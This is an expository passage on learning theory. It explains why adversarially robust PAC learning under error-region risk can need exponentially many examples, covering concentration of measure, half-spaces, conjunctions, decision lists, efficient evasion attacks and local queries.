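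Learning with polynomially many examples still fails under the product distribution, where the objection, taken literally, does not apply. The bits are independent, so none is a copy of another, and every string can occur, so we cannot dismiss any input as impossible.

I don't think this reply settles the matter. In the numerical example, fewer than one input in a hundred million differs from z on any relevant bit. Someone who refuses to count impossible inputs may not want to count inputs this rare either, especially when these rare inputs determine the score of almost every other input. Gourdeau calls the distribution behind the theorem badly behaved and quite unnatural. Gourdeau and colleagues also suggest that requiring a classifier to be correct throughout a ball may be too strong.

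The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but it doesn't show that learning under R_E is hard for the distributions we are likely to meet. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) treats assumptions about the distribution as essential and requires neighbouring strings to have similar probabilities, which excludes the construction with a tiny γ. Even under the uniform distribution, some simple classes need very large samples if the adversary can flip enough bits.

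## Why can error-region risk need exponentially many examples in high dimension?

The theorem about non-trivial classes relied on distributions designed to hide the difference between two concepts. Learning under error-region risk can also require very many examples under ordinary distributions, even if the learner knows the distribution in advance. In 2019 Diochnos and colleagues proved this for half-spaces when the inputs are independent normal variables. If the adversary may move each input by a small fraction of its length, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension n. Without an adversary, a number proportional to n is enough.

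Error-region risk can need exponentially many examples because a learner with m examples cannot reliably get its ordinary error far below 1/m, and in high dimension even a tiny error region lies close to almost every input.

### Small sets that are close to almost everything

Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each an independent standard normal variable. Nearly all inputs have a length between 98 and 102, and two random inputs are about 141 apart. The inputs with a negative first coordinate form a set of probability 1/2. Any input whose first coordinate is below 3 lies within distance 3 of this set, so the set is within distance 3 of 99.87% of inputs. This distance is small compared with the typical length of 100 because the length combines all 10,000 coordinates, while the inputs have a standard deviation of only 1 in any single direction.

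Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. For the Gaussian distribution, its exact form is an isoperimetric inequality that Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s. Among all sets of a given probability, half-spaces grow the least when we add every point within distance b. A half-space of probability α contains the inputs whose coordinate in some direction is below Φ⁻¹(α), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α. Expanding it by b moves this cutoff to Φ⁻¹(α) + b. The probability of the expanded error region is R_E, so a classifier with ordinary error α has

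$$R_E\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+b\big).$$

This holds for every classifier and every concept. The inequality already accounts for the least harmful arrangement of errors, so an improper learner cannot get around it by choosing where its errors fall.

| Ordinary error | Budget that forces R_E up to 0.5 | Budget that forces R_E up to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 | 7.1 |
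| 10⁻¹² | 7.0 | 9.4 |

In 10,000 dimensions, a budget of 1 is 1% of an input's typical length. A classifier that errs on one input in a million therefore fails on 99% of inputs if the adversary can move them by 7.1% of that length. Reducing the error rate by a factor of a million raises the required distance to only 9.4%.

The inequality does not contain n, but the dimension matters because a typical input has length √n, so a budget that is a fixed share of this length grows with n. A move of 7.1 units is about seven times the typical length in one dimension and 0.7% of it in a million dimensions. If the budget stays at 3 units, an ordinary error of about 9 in a million satisfies the inequality with R_E at 0.1 for every n, so this argument alone gives no bound that increases with n.

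### Other spaces, and a warning about units

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument to many other kinds of input. Earlier work had treated spheres, Gaussian inputs and bit strings separately, each with its own isoperimetric inequality. The general version needs only a rougher bound on expansion, so it works without identifying the sets that expand the least.

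Let κ(b) be the largest probability that can remain uncovered after we expand a set of probability at least 1/2 by distance b. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each n, for which

$$\kappa(b)\le k_1e^{-k_2b^2/n},$$

with the same positive constants k₁ and k₂ for every n.

This definition only covers sets that contain at least half of the probability, whereas a good classifier has a tiny error region. The proof in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* therefore applies the definition to the inputs that the adversary cannot move into the error region. Suppose the error region has probability greater than κ(b₁), but at least half of all inputs are further than b₁ from it. Expanding this safe half by b₁ leaves out a probability of at most κ(b₁). The error region has more probability than that, so the expansion must include part of it. Some safe input is then within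 b₁ of an error, which contradicts the assumption.

A budget of b₁ therefore brings more than half of the inputs within reach. The expanded region is now large enough for the definition to apply directly, and a further budget of b₂ leaves out at most κ(b₂). Solving for the two budgets shows that an adversary can raise an ordinary error of α to an R_E of at least 1 − β with a budget of about

$$b=\sqrt{\frac n{k_2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{k_1}{\alpha}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{k_1}{\beta}}\right).$$

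For Gaussian inputs, both constants can be 1/2. In 10,000 dimensions, the general method then gives a budget of 7.9% of the typical input length for raising an error of one in a million to an R_E of 0.99. The exact inequality gives 7.1%, so the general method is only slightly looser.

Other normal Lévy families include uniform distributions on a sphere, in a ball or in a cube with Euclidean distance, and strings of independent symbols with Hamming distance. Random permutations also qualify if distance is the number of positions where two permutations differ.

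The definition depends on the units of distance. Diochnos and colleagues scale distances so that a typical input has a length of about n. A standard Gaussian input has a typical length of only about √n, so we have to multiply its distances by √n before using their theorem. Their budget ρn then corresponds to ρ√n in ordinary units, which is the fraction ρ of the typical length in both cases. The conversion matters because a budget of √n is a small perturbation in their units but is enough to move a typical input to the origin in ordinary Gaussian units. Bit strings need no conversion, because Hamming distances already range up to n. The numerical examples for Gaussian inputs here use ordinary units.

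### From a small sample to a large risk

The second condition concerns the class of concepts. A class is α-close under a distribution if it contains two concepts that disagree on a random input with probability exactly α.

Half-spaces through the origin satisfy this for every α. If the angle between two boundaries is θ radians, the half-spaces disagree on a fraction θ/π of Gaussian inputs, so we can choose θ to get any α. For monotone conjunctions on uniform bit strings, α can be 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 2⁻ⁿ. The conjunctions of the first k − 1 bits and of the first k bits disagree when the first k − 1 bits are 1 and the next is 0, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

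The theorem requires pairs at every scale down to an exponentially small disagreement, up to a constant factor. Suppose a class has such pairs, the inputs form a normal Lévy family, and the adversary's budget is ρn, where ρ may depend on n and tends to zero. Then any learner that achieves an R_E of at most 0.9 with probability at least 0.51 needs

$$m\ge2^{\Omega(\rho^2n)}$$

examples, where Ω(ρ²n) stands for at least some positive constant times ρ²n. These targets are very lenient, which makes the lower bound stronger.

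**The sample usually misses the region where the concepts disagree.** For any sample size m, we can choose two concepts that disagree on about 1/(100m) of inputs. With probability at least 0.99, none of the m examples lies in the region where they disagree, so the learner outputs the same h for both targets. By the same two-concept argument as before, for at least one of the targets, the ordinary error of h is at least half the region's probability, with probability at least 0.495. This lower bound on the error is of order 1/m. This time the distribution is natural and does not depend on m.

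**The error region expands.** By the budget formula, an ordinary error of order 1/m becomes an R_E of 0.99 once the budget exceeds some constant times √(n ln m). More data is an ineffective defence because m appears only inside the logarithm. Squaring the number of examples, say from a million to a trillion, raises the budget an attacker needs by a factor of only about √2.

A learner that meets its target must withstand a budget of ρn, so ρn must be smaller than that constant times √(n ln m). Squaring both sides and dividing by n shows that ln m must be at least of order ρ²n, which is the bound.

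The limit of 0.9 applies to classifiers that give a fixed answer to each input. A classifier that answers by coin flip has an R_E of 1/2 if the adversary must choose its point before the flip. For randomized classifiers, Diochnos and colleagues use the region where h is wrong with probability at least 1/2. The same expansion argument then rules out an R_E of 0.49 rather than 0.9.

### What "every sublinear budget" means

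A budget is sublinear if it equals ρn for some ρ that tends to zero as n grows. Diochnos and colleagues state that a learner robust against *all* sublinear budgets needs 2^Ω(n) examples. The bound for a particular sublinear budget may be much weaker than this.

| Budget, for inputs of length about n | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|
| n/log n | 2^Ω(n/log² n) |
| n^0.9 | 2^Ω(n^0.8) |
| √n log² n | 2^Ω(log⁴ n) |
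| √n | a constant |

The third bound still grows faster than any polynomial in n, but the fourth doesn't grow, so the theorem gives no useful information about budgets of order √n.

The bound is fully exponential because the learner must commit to one sample size m(n) that works for every sublinear budget before the adversary picks the budget. Suppose the learner uses 2^(n^0.7) examples, which is less than exponential. The adversary can pick a budget of n^0.9, which is still sublinear but requires 2^Ω(n^0.8) examples, more than the learner has when n is large. The same argument rules out any sample size 2^(γn) with γ tending to zero. The adversary picks a budget of γ^(1/3)n, which is sublinear because γ tends to zero, and the required exponent is then of order γ^(2/3)n, which eventually exceeds γn.

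If the adversary's budget is instead a fixed percentage of the input's length, a single budget is enough to make the number of examples needed exponential in the dimension, as the Gaussian case shows.

### Ten percent of the length

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the adversary may move them by 10% of their typical length, and the learner must get R_E below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The isoperimetric inequality gives the largest ordinary error compatible with this R_E. Two half-spaces that disagree with twice that probability then give a lower bound on the number of examples needed. For at least one of the two, the learner fails with probability at least half the probability that the sample contains no input on which they disagree. To keep the probability of failure below 5%, the sample must include an input on which they disagree with probability at least 90%.

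| Dimension n | Budget b | Largest ordinary error allowed | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.011 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10²⁹ |
| 40,000 | 20 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

In ordinary learning, reaching an error of 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions takes on the order of 100,000 examples. Under attack with a budget of 10, even the much weaker target of R_E = 0.9 requires an ordinary error near 10⁻¹⁸, which is not achievable in practice.

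The 2026 results on corrupted-input risk also apply to this problem but guarantee very little. At a budget of 3, the adversary can push 99.7% of inputs across any boundary through the origin, so a learner that only has to come close to the best half-space could output any half-space with such a boundary. In the 2020 published version of *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give this as a reason to study R_E when the budget is large enough to change true labels.

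### Half-spaces with exact weights

For half-spaces through the origin, a direct geometric argument gives a much stronger bound than the isoperimetric inequality. Let w and v be vectors of length 1 such that c(x) is 1 when w·x ≥ 0 and h(x) is 1 when v·x ≥ 0. Consider the hyperplane of points with (v + w)·x = 0, which lies midway between the two boundaries. On it, v·x equals −w·x, so one product is positive and the other negative, unless both are zero. The two functions therefore disagree almost everywhere on this hyperplane, and the adversary can move any input within distance b of it into the error region, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. As before, the signed distance from an input to the hyperplane is a standard normal variable, so every half-space h in the class other than c has

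$$R_E\ge2\Phi(b)-1.$$

If v = −w, there is no such hyperplane, but then the two functions disagree almost everywhere and the bound holds anyway.

This bound does not depend on the angle between the boundaries. With a budget of 1, R_E is at least 0.68 for any wrong half-space, and with a budget of 3 it is at least 0.997, even if h and c disagree on only one input in a trillion. For the same ordinary error and a budget of 3, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that R_E is at least about 0.00003. Its guarantee is weaker because it also covers error regions far out in one direction, where few inputs are nearby. The error region of two half-spaces is a thin double wedge through the middle of the distribution, close to nearly all inputs.

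A proper learner therefore has to find c exactly. If weights can be any real numbers, a finite sample always leaves a continuous range of possible directions for w, so the learner has probability zero of finding a random target half-space exactly.

This limit also applies to improper learners. For any sample size, two half-spaces c₁ and c₂ can be so close together that the sample almost certainly contains no point where they disagree. By the triangle inequality for R_E, the risks of any hypothesis h against c₁ and c₂ sum to at least 2Φ(b) − 1. So no number of examples can guarantee an R_E below Φ(b) − 1/2, which is 0.34 for a budget of 1 and 0.499 for a budget of 3.

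Diochnos and colleagues mention that learning is impossible when weights are exact real numbers, but they consider this unrealistic because computers store weights with finite precision. Finite precision makes the class finite, so a learner with enough examples eventually identifies the target and reaches an R_E of zero. They prefer the exponential bound because it also covers finite classes, if these contain sufficiently close pairs of concepts.

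This condition demands more precision than it may seem to. Suppose every weight is a whole number between −2ᵏ and 2ᵏ. For two weight vectors that point in different directions, the product of their squared lengths minus the square of their dot product is a positive whole number, so it is at least 1. This limits how small the angle between them can be, and it follows that two different half-spaces disagree on at least

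$$\frac1{\pi n4^k}$$

of all inputs. A learner that gets its ordinary error below this value has found the target.

For n = 10,000 and k = 8, the smallest possible disagreement is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The standard bound for finite classes, which divides the logarithm of the number of hypotheses by the target error, shows that about 10¹⁴ examples are enough to bring the error below this value. That sample is still enormous, but it is far smaller than 10²⁹ and makes R_E zero for every budget. If k stays fixed while n grows, the number of examples grows only in proportion to n². So for half-spaces, the requirement can be exponential in n only if the number of bits per weight grows in proportion to n.

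A computer can represent each conjunction without rounding, as a list of n yes-or-no choices. Two conjunctions can still disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ strings, so the exponential bound holds for this class.

### Bit strings and typical targets

For uniformly random bit strings, the sets that expand the least are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within some number of bit flips of a given string. Diochnos and colleagues used this fact in 2018 to calculate how many flips are enough to increase any classifier's error.

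| Starting from an ordinary error of 1% | Flips, for large n | Flips, proved for every n |
|---|---|---|
| To reach an R_E of 0.5 | 1.17√n | 1.52√n |
| To reach an R_E of 0.99 | 2.34√n | 3.04√n |
| To make every input fail, on average per input | 1.17√n | 1.53√n |

With 10,000 bits, 234 flips, or 2.3% of the string, raise the error from 1% to 99%. This matches the Gaussian calculation, because the number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50, so 234 flips are about 4.7 standard deviations.

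The budget in the last row limits the average number of bit flips per input rather than the number in each input. The adversary flips no bits in inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and more than the average in inputs far from the error region. Direct calculations for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits agree with the figures for large n, so those figures are good approximations at realistic sizes.

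Diochnos and colleagues show that the lower bound for half-spaces applies to at least half of the possible targets, not just a few peculiar ones. The proof pairs a uniformly random half-space through the origin with a second one, made by rotating the first one's boundary by a small fixed angle in a random direction. Taken by itself, the second half-space is also uniformly random. By the two-concept argument, the learner fails on at least one member of every pair. If it failed on fewer than half of all half-spaces, some pairs would contain no failure, so it must fail on at least half.

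### Removing a few training examples

Diochnos and colleagues also consider a hybrid attack, in which an adversary first removes a small fraction λ of the training examples and then alters the test inputs. The adversary picks two concepts that disagree on about λ of all inputs and deletes every training example on which they disagree. The remaining labels are all correct, but no learner can tell the two concepts apart, however much data it has, so for at least one target the ordinary error stays at λ/2 or more. With Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions, removing about one example in a million is enough to raise R_E to 0.99 at a budget of 7.2. In general, a budget of order √(n log n) makes PAC learning impossible even when λ is as small as one divided by any fixed power of n. (The 2019 paper states this budget as order √n, but its proof needs the logarithmic factor, which the 2020 version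 includes.) Classical results on malicious training data also rule out learning, but they require the adversary to change a constant fraction of the examples.

### Can an attacker find the errors?

Concentration implies that an error exists near almost every input, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. If finding one took more time than any attacker has, a classifier with a high R_E might still be safe in practice.

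For half-spaces the search is easy, because an attacker who knows v and w needs only one short calculation to move the input straight to the hyperplane midway between the two boundaries.

Trying random changes does not work for an arbitrary error region. Suppose the error region consists of the 10,000-bit strings with at most 5,000 ones, and the input has 5,050 ones. Flipping any 50 of those ones moves the input into the error region. But 100 random flips hit ones and zeros about equally often, and the chance that they reduce the number of ones by at least 50 is below one in a million. An attacker can easily work out which bits to flip for this simple region, but a general method has to work for error regions of any shape.

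Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found a general polynomial-time attack for inputs with independent coordinates when changes are measured by Hamming distance. If the ordinary error is a constant such as 1%, the attack changes on the order of √n of the n coordinates and turns nearly every input into one the classifier gets wrong. The attacker needs only random inputs and black-box access to the classifier's answer and the true label at points of its choice. The method stops working when the ordinary error falls to around 1/√n, and good classifiers usually have lower error than that.

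*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this limit. Its attack goes through the coordinates in order and tracks the chance of ending in the error region if all later coordinates were random. This chance starts at the ordinary error α. At each coordinate, the attack switches to the value that makes this chance highest if doing so would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, where λ is now a small threshold, or if keeping the current value would divide it by at least e^λ. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate unchanged.

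The logarithm of the chance shows why few changes are enough. It starts at ln α and has to end at 0, where the input is certain to be an error. Every change raises it by at least λ. Every unchanged coordinate lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. If K is the expected number of changes, then

$$\lambda K-\frac{n\lambda^2}2\le\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

The best choice of λ gives K ≤ √(2n ln(1/α)). With 10,000 coordinates and an ordinary error of one in a million, this bound is about 526 changes. On uniform bit strings, roughly 350 well-chosen flips would make 99% of inputs fail, so the efficient attack is within a factor of two of what concentration guarantees.

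The attacker cannot calculate the chances of error exactly, so it estimates them by completing the string at random many times and counting errors. If the chance becomes too small to estimate, the attack gives up, but Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens. Most of the completed strings are far from the original input, although the final answer is close to it. Etesami and colleagues also prove that, for some error regions, any method needs exponentially many queries if it only examines points within the allowed distance or fixes all its queries in advance.

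The attack's running time is polynomial in n and 1/α, so at an ordinary error of 10⁻²⁹ the attack is as impractical as collecting the 10²⁹ examples needed to reach that error. But for at least some targets, a learner with m examples generally has an ordinary error of order 1/m or more. If m is polynomial in n, the attack therefore also takes polynomial time. So for conjunctions on uniform bit strings, a learner with polynomially many examples fails even against efficient attackers, provided their budget is somewhat larger than √n.

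These guarantees cover a limited set of problems. For Gaussian inputs, Etesami and colleagues prove their result for distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, not for Euclidean distance. The attacker must also be able to look up true labels, which is harder in practice than querying a classifier.

For some other problems, limiting the attacker's computing power does protect the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning task with a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat using small changes, but that a polynomial-time attacker cannot defeat without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. The paper also shows that any such task requires computational problems that are hard on average, so proving unconditionally that such a task exists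 would settle a major open question in complexity theory. This doesn't contradict the efficient attacks, which work only for particular kinds of distribution and sufficiently large budgets.

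## How many flipped bits make the sample size grow faster than any polynomial?

On uniformly random n-bit strings, the concentration bound only becomes useful once the adversary can flip more than about √n bits, which is 100 bits when n is 10,000. For conjunctions, Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that no polynomial number of examples is enough under R_E if the number of bits the adversary can flip grows faster than log n, which is much smaller than √n (about 13 in base 2 when n is 10,000).

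In 2022 Gourdeau and colleagues made the bound explicit by showing that, for any constant κ below 2 and any large enough budget b, learning monotone conjunctions requires at least 2^(κb) examples. They also showed that polynomially many examples are enough when the budget is of order log n, so log n is the threshold for this class.

### Two conjunctions with no variable in common

The proof uses two monotone conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, that each have 2b variables and share none. A random string satisfies each of them with probability 4^(−b), independently of the other. The probability that both label all m training examples 0 is therefore

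$$(1-4^{-b})^{2m}.$$

When b = 10, each conjunction has 20 variables. A sample of 2^17 = 131,072 examples then has a 0.78 probability of giving the learner no information about which of the two conjunctions is the target.

An adversary with ten flips can usually make c₁ and c₂ disagree. If at least ten of c₂'s variables are 1 in the input, the adversary sets the others to 1. Then c₂ outputs 1, while c₁ almost always outputs 0 because none of its variables has changed. This works on 59% of inputs. The adversary can do the same with c₁'s variables instead, and at least one of the two methods works on 83% of inputs.

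By the triangle inequality for R_E, the learner's risks against the two targets then add up to at least 0.83. So for at least one target, R_E is above 0.41 with probability at least 0.38.

For other budgets, the sample is uninformative with probability at least 1/2 when m is below about 0.35 × 4^b. The average R_E is then above 10% for at least one target. A learner that reaches 5% risk with 95% confidence has an average below 10%, so it needs at least about 0.35 × 4^b examples. Writing this bound as 2^(κb) absorbs the factor of 0.35 into a smaller κ. Gourdeau notes that κ = 1 works for budgets of at least 2, and κ = 1.7 for budgets of at least 6.

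Without an adversary, a number of examples proportional to n is enough. For n = 10,000 bits and the same 5% targets, the standard bound for finite classes gives about 140,000 examples. If an adversary can flip 13 bits, the learner needs at least 23 million examples, and if it can flip 20, at least 380 billion.

If b is a fixed multiple of log n, 4^b is a fixed power of n, so it is polynomial. If b grows faster than log n, the exponent grows without bound, and 4^b eventually exceeds every polynomial.

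This bound is much stronger than the concentration bound because it uses the shape of the error region, while the concentration bound must hold even for the sets that expand the least. In 10,000 dimensions, a Hamming ball with probability 2^(−20) needs about 240 flips to expand to half of all strings. The set of strings that satisfy a conjunction of 20 variables has the same probability but needs only ten flips.

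The lower bound also holds for any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, since c₁ and c₂ are still possible targets and the proof allows any hypothesis h. Gourdeau and colleagues list three such classes:

- CNF formulas, which require every clause in a list to hold, where a clause is an "or" of bits or negated bits.
- Decision lists, which apply a sequence of if-then rules.
- Half-spaces, because a conjunction of k bits outputs 1 exactly when those bits add up to at least k.

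### Distributions without sudden jumps

The matching positive results hold for log-Lipschitz distributions, which include the uniform distribution. A distribution is log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit of any string changes the probability by at most a factor of r, for some constant r ≥ 1.

The uniform distribution has r = 1. Independent bits also qualify if none of them is too predictable. Some dependence between bits is allowed. For example, if the second bit copies the first with probability 0.9 and all other bits are fair coin flips, then r = 9. If the second bit always copies the first, the distribution does not qualify, because strings in which the two bits differ have probability zero. The definition therefore excludes the two-bit example that no learner can handle.

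It also excludes some ordinary data. If a form has five boxes and people always tick exactly one, flipping any one of those bits produces a record that never occurs.

The definition implies that each bit takes each of its two values with probability at least p = 1/(1 + r), whatever the other bits are. The proofs rely on this bound, which means that any particular values of k bits occur together with probability at least p^k.

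### Why an ordinary learner can resist log n flips

For conjunctions, the robust learner is Find-S, which starts with all n variables and drops each one that is 0 in any example labeled 1. It is robust for different reasons on short and long targets.

**Short targets.** Suppose the target has L variables. An example that satisfies the target and has a 0 at some irrelevant variable leads Find-S to drop that variable. Such an example occurs with probability at least p^(L+1). With probability at least 1 − δ, Find-S therefore drops every irrelevant variable after

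$$m=\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{p^{L+1}}$$

examples. It has then found the target exactly, so R_E is zero for any budget. If L is of order log n, this number is polynomial in n.

**Long targets.** Find-S never drops a variable that belongs to the target, so h can be wrong only on strings that satisfy the target. To cause an error, the adversary must set all L of the target's variables to 1. On average at least pL of them are 0, and a standard bound on sums of dependent variables gives

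$$\Pr(\text{at most } pL/2 \text{ of them are } 0)\le e^{-p^2L/8}.$$

If L is at least 2b/p and at least (8/p²) ln(1/ε), the adversary succeeds against the learner's classifier on at most a fraction ε of inputs, even though the learner does not know the target.

The learner works without knowing which case holds, as long as it has enough examples to identify every target too short for the second argument to apply. When b is of order log n, the cutoff length is of order log n + log(1/ε), so the sample size is polynomial in n and 1/ε.

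For 1,000 uniformly random bits, ten flips and 5% targets, we can replace the general inequality with exact binomial probabilities. A random string has at most ten zeros among 30 given bits with probability 4.9%, so target functions of 30 or more variables are safe. Identifying all shorter target functions takes about 11 billion examples. The lower bound for ten flips is far smaller, at about 360,000.

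The gap matters less as the budget grows. For any fixed ε, the cutoff length under the uniform distribution is 2b plus a term of order √b. The sample size is therefore 4^b multiplied by ln(n/δ) and by a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in b. It follows that the 2 in the condition κ < 2 is the best possible for this class.

### Decision lists

A 1-decision list is a sequence of rules that each test one bit, such as "if bit 3 is 1, answer 0; otherwise, if bit 7 is 0, answer 1", with a default answer at the end. In 2021 Gourdeau and colleagues proved that an ordinary learner for these lists also resists on the order of log n flips if its ordinary error is small enough.

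Suppose the target c and the learned list h label some string differently, and each label comes from one of that list's first d rules. Together, these rules test at most 2d bits. The two lists disagree on every string with the same values at those bits, so the ordinary error is at least p^(2d). So if the ordinary error is below p^(2d), c and h agree on every string that both lists label within their first d rules.

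The adversary can then cause an error only by getting the input past the first d rules of one of the lists. This requires d particular bits to have the right values, as satisfying a long conjunction did. If d is at least 2b/p and at least (8/p²) ln(2/ε), the adversary can do this for each list on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs, so R_E is at most ε.

When b is of order log n, a value of d logarithmic in n and 1/ε meets both conditions. The required ordinary error p^(2d) is then the inverse of a polynomial, so an ordinary learner can reach it with polynomially many examples.

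A polynomial sample size can still be impractically large. For uniform bits and a budget of log₂ n flipped bits, the proof requires an ordinary error of at most n^(−8), which is 10^(−16) for 100 bits. Gourdeau and colleagues also point out that log n is the threshold only because they require a polynomial sample size. If we allow M examples instead, the same argument for uniform bits covers budgets up to about (log₂ M)/8.

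In a k-decision list, each rule can test up to k bits. The standard approach without an attacker is to treat every possible test as a new bit and learn a 1-decision list over the new bits. This fails under attack because each original bit appears in many tests, so flipping log n original bits can change a number of new bits at least proportional to n.

In their 2022 proof, Gourdeau and colleagues work with the original bits. They describe the strings on which c and h disagree by a collection of CNF formulas with at most k bits per clause. From each formula, they pick as many clauses as possible such that no two share a variable.

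If there are many such clauses, a random string violates a substantial share of them. Each flip can repair at most one, so log n flips are usually not enough to satisfy the formula. If there are only a few such clauses, the proof splits into cases, one for each way of setting their variables. Every other clause contains at least one of these variables, so fixing their values leaves clauses of at most k − 1 bits, and the same argument can be applied to these shorter clauses.

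This result covers every fixed k, but the polynomial's degree in n is very large. It is of order k · 8^k · (1 + r)^(2k²), which equals 32,768 for k = 2 and uniform bits. The 2021 paper had given better bounds for 2-decision lists and for lists without negated bits. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner designed for robustness might need far fewer examples than an ordinary learner trained to a very small error.

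### Parities and majorities

Conjunctions are hard because two of them can disagree on very few strings. Parities, which output 1 if a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, are easier because any two different parities disagree with probability at least p under a log-Lipschitz distribution. So a learner that outputs a parity with ordinary error below p has found the target, and its R_E is zero even if the adversary can flip all n bits.

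For 100 uniformly random bits, 105 examples identify the correct parity function with 95% confidence, because each of the roughly 2^100 wrong parities fits all 105 examples with probability 2^(−105). Every input's label can be changed by flipping one bit, so frequent label changes alone do not make learning under R_E require many examples.

A majority function outputs 1 if more than half of a chosen odd-sized set of bits are 1. Gourdeau shows that a learner can identify it exactly under the uniform distribution using on the order of n log(n/δ) examples. The learner measures how often each bit agrees with the label. A bit outside the set agrees half the time, while a bit inside it agrees more often because it decides the label whenever the other bits in the set are evenly split. With 100 bits, each bit in the set agrees with the label at least 8 percentage points more often than it disagrees,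 and about 10,000 examples are enough to detect this for all of them.

The same method works for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the cube and whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. A conjunction also has weights of 0 and 1, but its boundary is far from the centre, so any single bit in it rarely decides the label. The method would therefore need a number of examples exponential in the conjunction's length.

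### Decision trees and the open cases

A decision tree tests one bit at a time, and each result determines the next test. The argument for 1-decision lists also works for trees, with the depth of a leaf in place of a rule's position in the list. Gourdeau and colleagues show that R_E stays below ε against log n flips if the ordinary error is below a certain polynomial in ε, 1/n and the reciprocal of the two trees' combined size.

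They present this as a relation between the two risks rather than a learning result, because no efficient algorithm for learning decision trees is known. If we count only examples and not running time, a learner can search for the smallest tree that fits the sample, and polynomially many examples are enough for trees of polynomial size.

| Class | Distribution | Largest budget that polynomially many examples can handle |
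|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | all | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| k-decision lists, for fixed k | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | log-Lipschitz | order log n, ignoring computing time |
| Parities | log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majorities | uniform | n |
| Half-spaces | log-Lipschitz | at most order log n |

Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether every ordinary learner with polynomial sample complexity also resists log n flips under the uniform distribution. The answer to the question as worded is no, and a class of two functions is enough to show it.

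The example uses a Hamming code, a set of strings designed for correcting transmission errors. The 127-bit code contains one in every 128 strings of that length, and every string outside the code is one flip away from a string in it. Divide a string of 1,270 bits into ten blocks of 127, and let S be the set of strings whose blocks all belong to the code. A random string is in S with probability 2^(−70), but ten flips, one per block, are enough to move any string into S. The base-2 logarithm of 1,270 is 10.3, so ten flips are within the budget.

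Suppose a class contains two functions, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Without an adversary, 74 examples are enough to learn this class to 5% error with 95% confidence under any distribution. But a learner would need on the order of 10^21 uniformly random examples to see a member of S. Until it sees one, it cannot tell the two functions apart, and its R_E is at least 1/2 for one of them. If the number of blocks grows like log n, the probability of S shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n.

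This class is artificial, so more natural classes may still fit the pattern. The main case Gourdeau leaves open is half-spaces, with log n as the suggested threshold. The result for majorities is weak evidence about half-spaces in general, because two half-spaces with large and varied weights can disagree on far fewer strings than two majorities can.

Newer work on half-spaces addresses different problems. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, also study uniform bit strings, but their adversary corrupts training examples rather than test inputs. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) covers changes to test inputs, but for a family of continuous distributions including the Gaussian. Its algorithm minimises the ordinary error plus the probability that an input lies close to the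 classifier's own boundary. That sum is an upper bound on R_C but not on R_E.

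## Can asking about nearby points remove the cost?

Under error-region risk, a learner with only random examples fails because it never sees the labels of the points an adversary can reach. Even if it can request those labels one at a time, it still needs exponentially many labels to learn conjunctions. A stronger kind of query, which tests a whole hypothesis on a ball, makes many classes learnable for every distribution.

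### Requesting one label at a time

In 1992 Baum and Lang let a learning algorithm request the label of any image of a handwritten character. The images it requested often looked meaningless to the people labeling them. Awasthi and Feldman (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, therefore allowed requests only within a fixed distance, called the query radius, of a training example. They showed that, under ordinary error, a radius of order log n bit flips makes polynomial-size decision trees learnable in polynomial time when the bits are independent.

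Local membership queries also help some classes under R_E. If the target is a parity, the learner can take any example, flip each bit in turn and ask for the new label. The label changes exactly when the bit belongs to the parity, so n queries identify the target for every distribution and every budget, which random examples alone cannot do.

Conjunctions are harder. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved that, under the uniform distribution, 2^b examples and 2^(b−1) local membership queries are not enough to robustly learn conjunctions that may contain negated bits. This holds for any budget b between 2 and n/4 and any query radius.

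The proof picks two disjoint sets of 2b bits. Each set has 4^b conjunctions that use all of its bits, one for each choice of which bits to negate. Every string satisfies exactly one conjunction per set, so a label of 0 rules out only one candidate per set. For b = 10, each set has about a million candidates. Until some string gets the label 1, the learner can't tell which set the target uses, and a conjunction from one set has an R_E of at least 15/32 against one from the other.

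The same count gives a stronger bound than they state. After 4^b/4 labels from examples and queries combined, the learner has ruled out at most a quarter of the candidates in each set, and its average R_E is still above 11%. For b = 20, achieving 5% risk with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 275 billion labels.

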